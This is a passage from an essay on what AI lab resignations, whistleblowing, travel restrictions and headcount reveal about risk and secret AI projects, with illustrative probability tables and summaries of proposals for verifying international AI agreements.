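Companies lose staff even when nothing is wrong, and a company that grows fivefold should have about five times as many public resignations even if each employee is as worried as before. Anthropic reported about 5,300 employees in its prospectus, up from about 1,000 in November 2024, according to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. If 5 per cent of them left each year, that would be about 265 people, or five a week. Zarkesh says that few people leave, so the real number may be lower.

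As an invented example, suppose an analyst expects two public warnings a year from departing staff at a laboratory with nothing unusual to hide, and four if the staff have seen something alarming. She starts with a 20 per cent probability that they have seen something alarming. The table is based on the assumption that people decide independently whether to speak out.

| Public warnings in the year | Likelihood ratio | Probability that staff have seen something alarming |
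| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.27 | 6 per cent |
| 2 | 0.54 | 12 per cent |
| 3 | 1.1 | 21 per cent |
| 4 | 2.2 | 35 per cent |
| 6 | 8.7 | 68 per cent |

A single warning should make her less worried, because she expected two anyway. The last row gives the warnings too much weight if one resignation encourages the next. Coxon's post did urge other researchers to call for different conditions.

Exit agreements can hide warnings. When the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company made him choose between signing a promise not to criticise it and risking shares he had already earned. He refused to sign but kept the shares. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press reported them in May 2024. Until then, silence from former staff gave outsiders almost no reassurance, because people had the same reason to stay quiet whether or not they were worried.

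Money also affects when people leave. Coxon resigned before all his Anthropic shares had vested, which suggests that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong. He kept his stake in OpenAI, called it "blood money" at Stanford in November and added, "I like money, bro". After people mocked him, he promised to give its full value to AI safety organisations. Other employees may wait until they can sell their shares. If many people leave Anthropic in the year or so after its listing, the listing will be the most likely explanation.

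Publicity makes some exits look more important than others. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that Robinson admitted in his essay that a resignation like his had become "something of a cliché". As public resignations become more common, each one takes less courage and reveals less. Companies also shape the reasons people give. Amodei asks recruits who have turned down other companies to tell those companies which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. He wants to push competitors to adopt the same practices, but this also means that some people give their reasons for moving to Anthropic at its request.

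The people who stay are the hardest to interpret. Some presumably think the risks are acceptable. Others hope to have some influence, and Coxon described staying as a way of coping with powerlessness. OpenAI's dismissals gave remaining staff another reason to be careful, since its security team had asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The three said they feared that staff would now speak less freely. If so, silence at OpenAI after October 2026 is weaker evidence that all is well than earlier silence was.

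Some people stay and talk anonymously. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described internal debates about models that many employees no longer believed anyone could release safely. Readers can't check who the sources are or whether they talked to one another, but they can check that powerful unreleased models exist, because the companies have publicly presented mathematical proofs that such models produced. The sources disagreed about whether anyone can make these models safe, which is a matter of opinion. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which does little to contradict the sources.

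### Would a secret AI project show?

The resignations above come from well-known companies. A government or company might also run a project whose existence is secret, and the traditional way to detect one would be to look for researchers who have vanished or can no longer travel.

China has reportedly restricted the travel of some AI staff. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some staff of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek could not travel freely. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so it is unclear how many researchers the restrictions covered. The restrictions also came soon after DeepSeek became world-famous for a model that anyone could download.

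A government might restrict AI researchers' travel because they work on a secret project, or equally because it fears that a competitor will hire them or that a foreign government will question or detain them. Saddam Hussein forbade his nuclear scientists to leave Iraq even when he had no active bomb programme. Travel limits would be stronger evidence of a secret project if they covered researchers whose employer had released nothing and had no obvious commercial secrets to protect.

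Watching scientists also reveals less about AI work than about weapons work. Nuclear specialists have to go where the uranium is, which is why the Soviet Union built closed cities for them. AI researchers can use a distant data centre from an ordinary office, so nobody has to disappear. Their skills don't point to secret work either, because training a secret model takes much the same expertise as training a public one, and thousands of companies want people with that expertise. AI laboratories already keep their most important methods to themselves, so a secret project would not cause a sudden gap in publications like the one Georgy Flerov noticed.

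Several groups of researchers have nevertheless proposed ways to enforce an international agreement that limits AI, and people are central to them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies first list the individuals and organisations most likely to do forbidden research, much as they did for secret weapons programmes. They could then:

- interview the researchers and people close to them
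- look through financial records for hiring or for rented AI chips
- run false recruitment drives to catch people willing to join a secret project

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that an employee in an interview, unlike a whistleblower, might reveal a violation by accident. An interviewee might also reveal legitimate secrets, so the paper proposes limiting the questions to a narrow range agreed beforehand. National intelligence agencies don't need the other side's cooperation, and weaker states could rely on the findings of stronger states they trust.

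*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes protecting whistleblowers with guarantees of asylum and with reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. It rates both interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, but this rating covers how soon governments could set them up, not how many violations they would catch. In Iraq, private interviews gave scientists little protection from their own government. Asylum helps scientists who can get out with their families, but a government that expects defections will try to prevent that.

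Whistleblowing could work better for AI than it did for bombs because the people involved may be afraid of what they are building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, makes this argument about people in secret projects, and the resignations of 2026 support it, at least for American companies. The draft also suggests that states could pay genuine whistleblowers, but concedes that this might look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

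The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on the size of its team. As a rough guess, suppose each member has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others.

| People in the project | Chance that at least one reports it within a year |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 per cent |
| 50 | 39 per cent |
| 500 | 99 per cent |

A project can improve its chances of staying secret by choosing loyal people, but colleagues who talk to each other may find the courage to speak out together. An agency that collects reports would also receive false ones. If one in a thousand of a country's 100,000 AI specialists made a mistaken or malicious report each year, investigators would have to sort through 100 false reports, perhaps to find a single true one.

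### When AI does more of the research

A secret project will need fewer people if AI systems can do part of the work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and people still supervised the work Claude led.

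A rough estimate of the effect of such a change is still possible. If a project of 50 people could cut staff in proportion to the work that AI led, it would need 37 people when AI led 26 per cent of the work, and the chance of a report within a year would fall from 39 to 31 per cent. If AI led 80 per cent, the project would need ten people, and the chance would be 10 per cent. The real effect could be smaller, since a company may use AI to do more research with the same staff.

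Anthropic's workforce grew about fivefold in two years while Claude took over more of the work. An outsider who judged the company's research by its headcount would have been right that it was expanding, but could not have seen how much of the work passed to Claude between February and August. An outsider could also infer too much from a fall in the number of researchers. When Anthropic moved researchers to safety in 2026, the number who remained on capabilities was a poorer measure of how fast its models would improve than it would have been two years earlier.

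Computing power is harder to hide than people and harder to do without, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, however few researchers are in charge. Companies could also publish measurements of their models. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI released figures on how well its models predict text, a kind of information Zarkesh describes as among the most closely guarded at these companies. He warns that such figures are only a rough indicator of the harm a model could do. Their accuracy also depends on the company reporting honestly, and its own staff would be best placed to notice a false figure.
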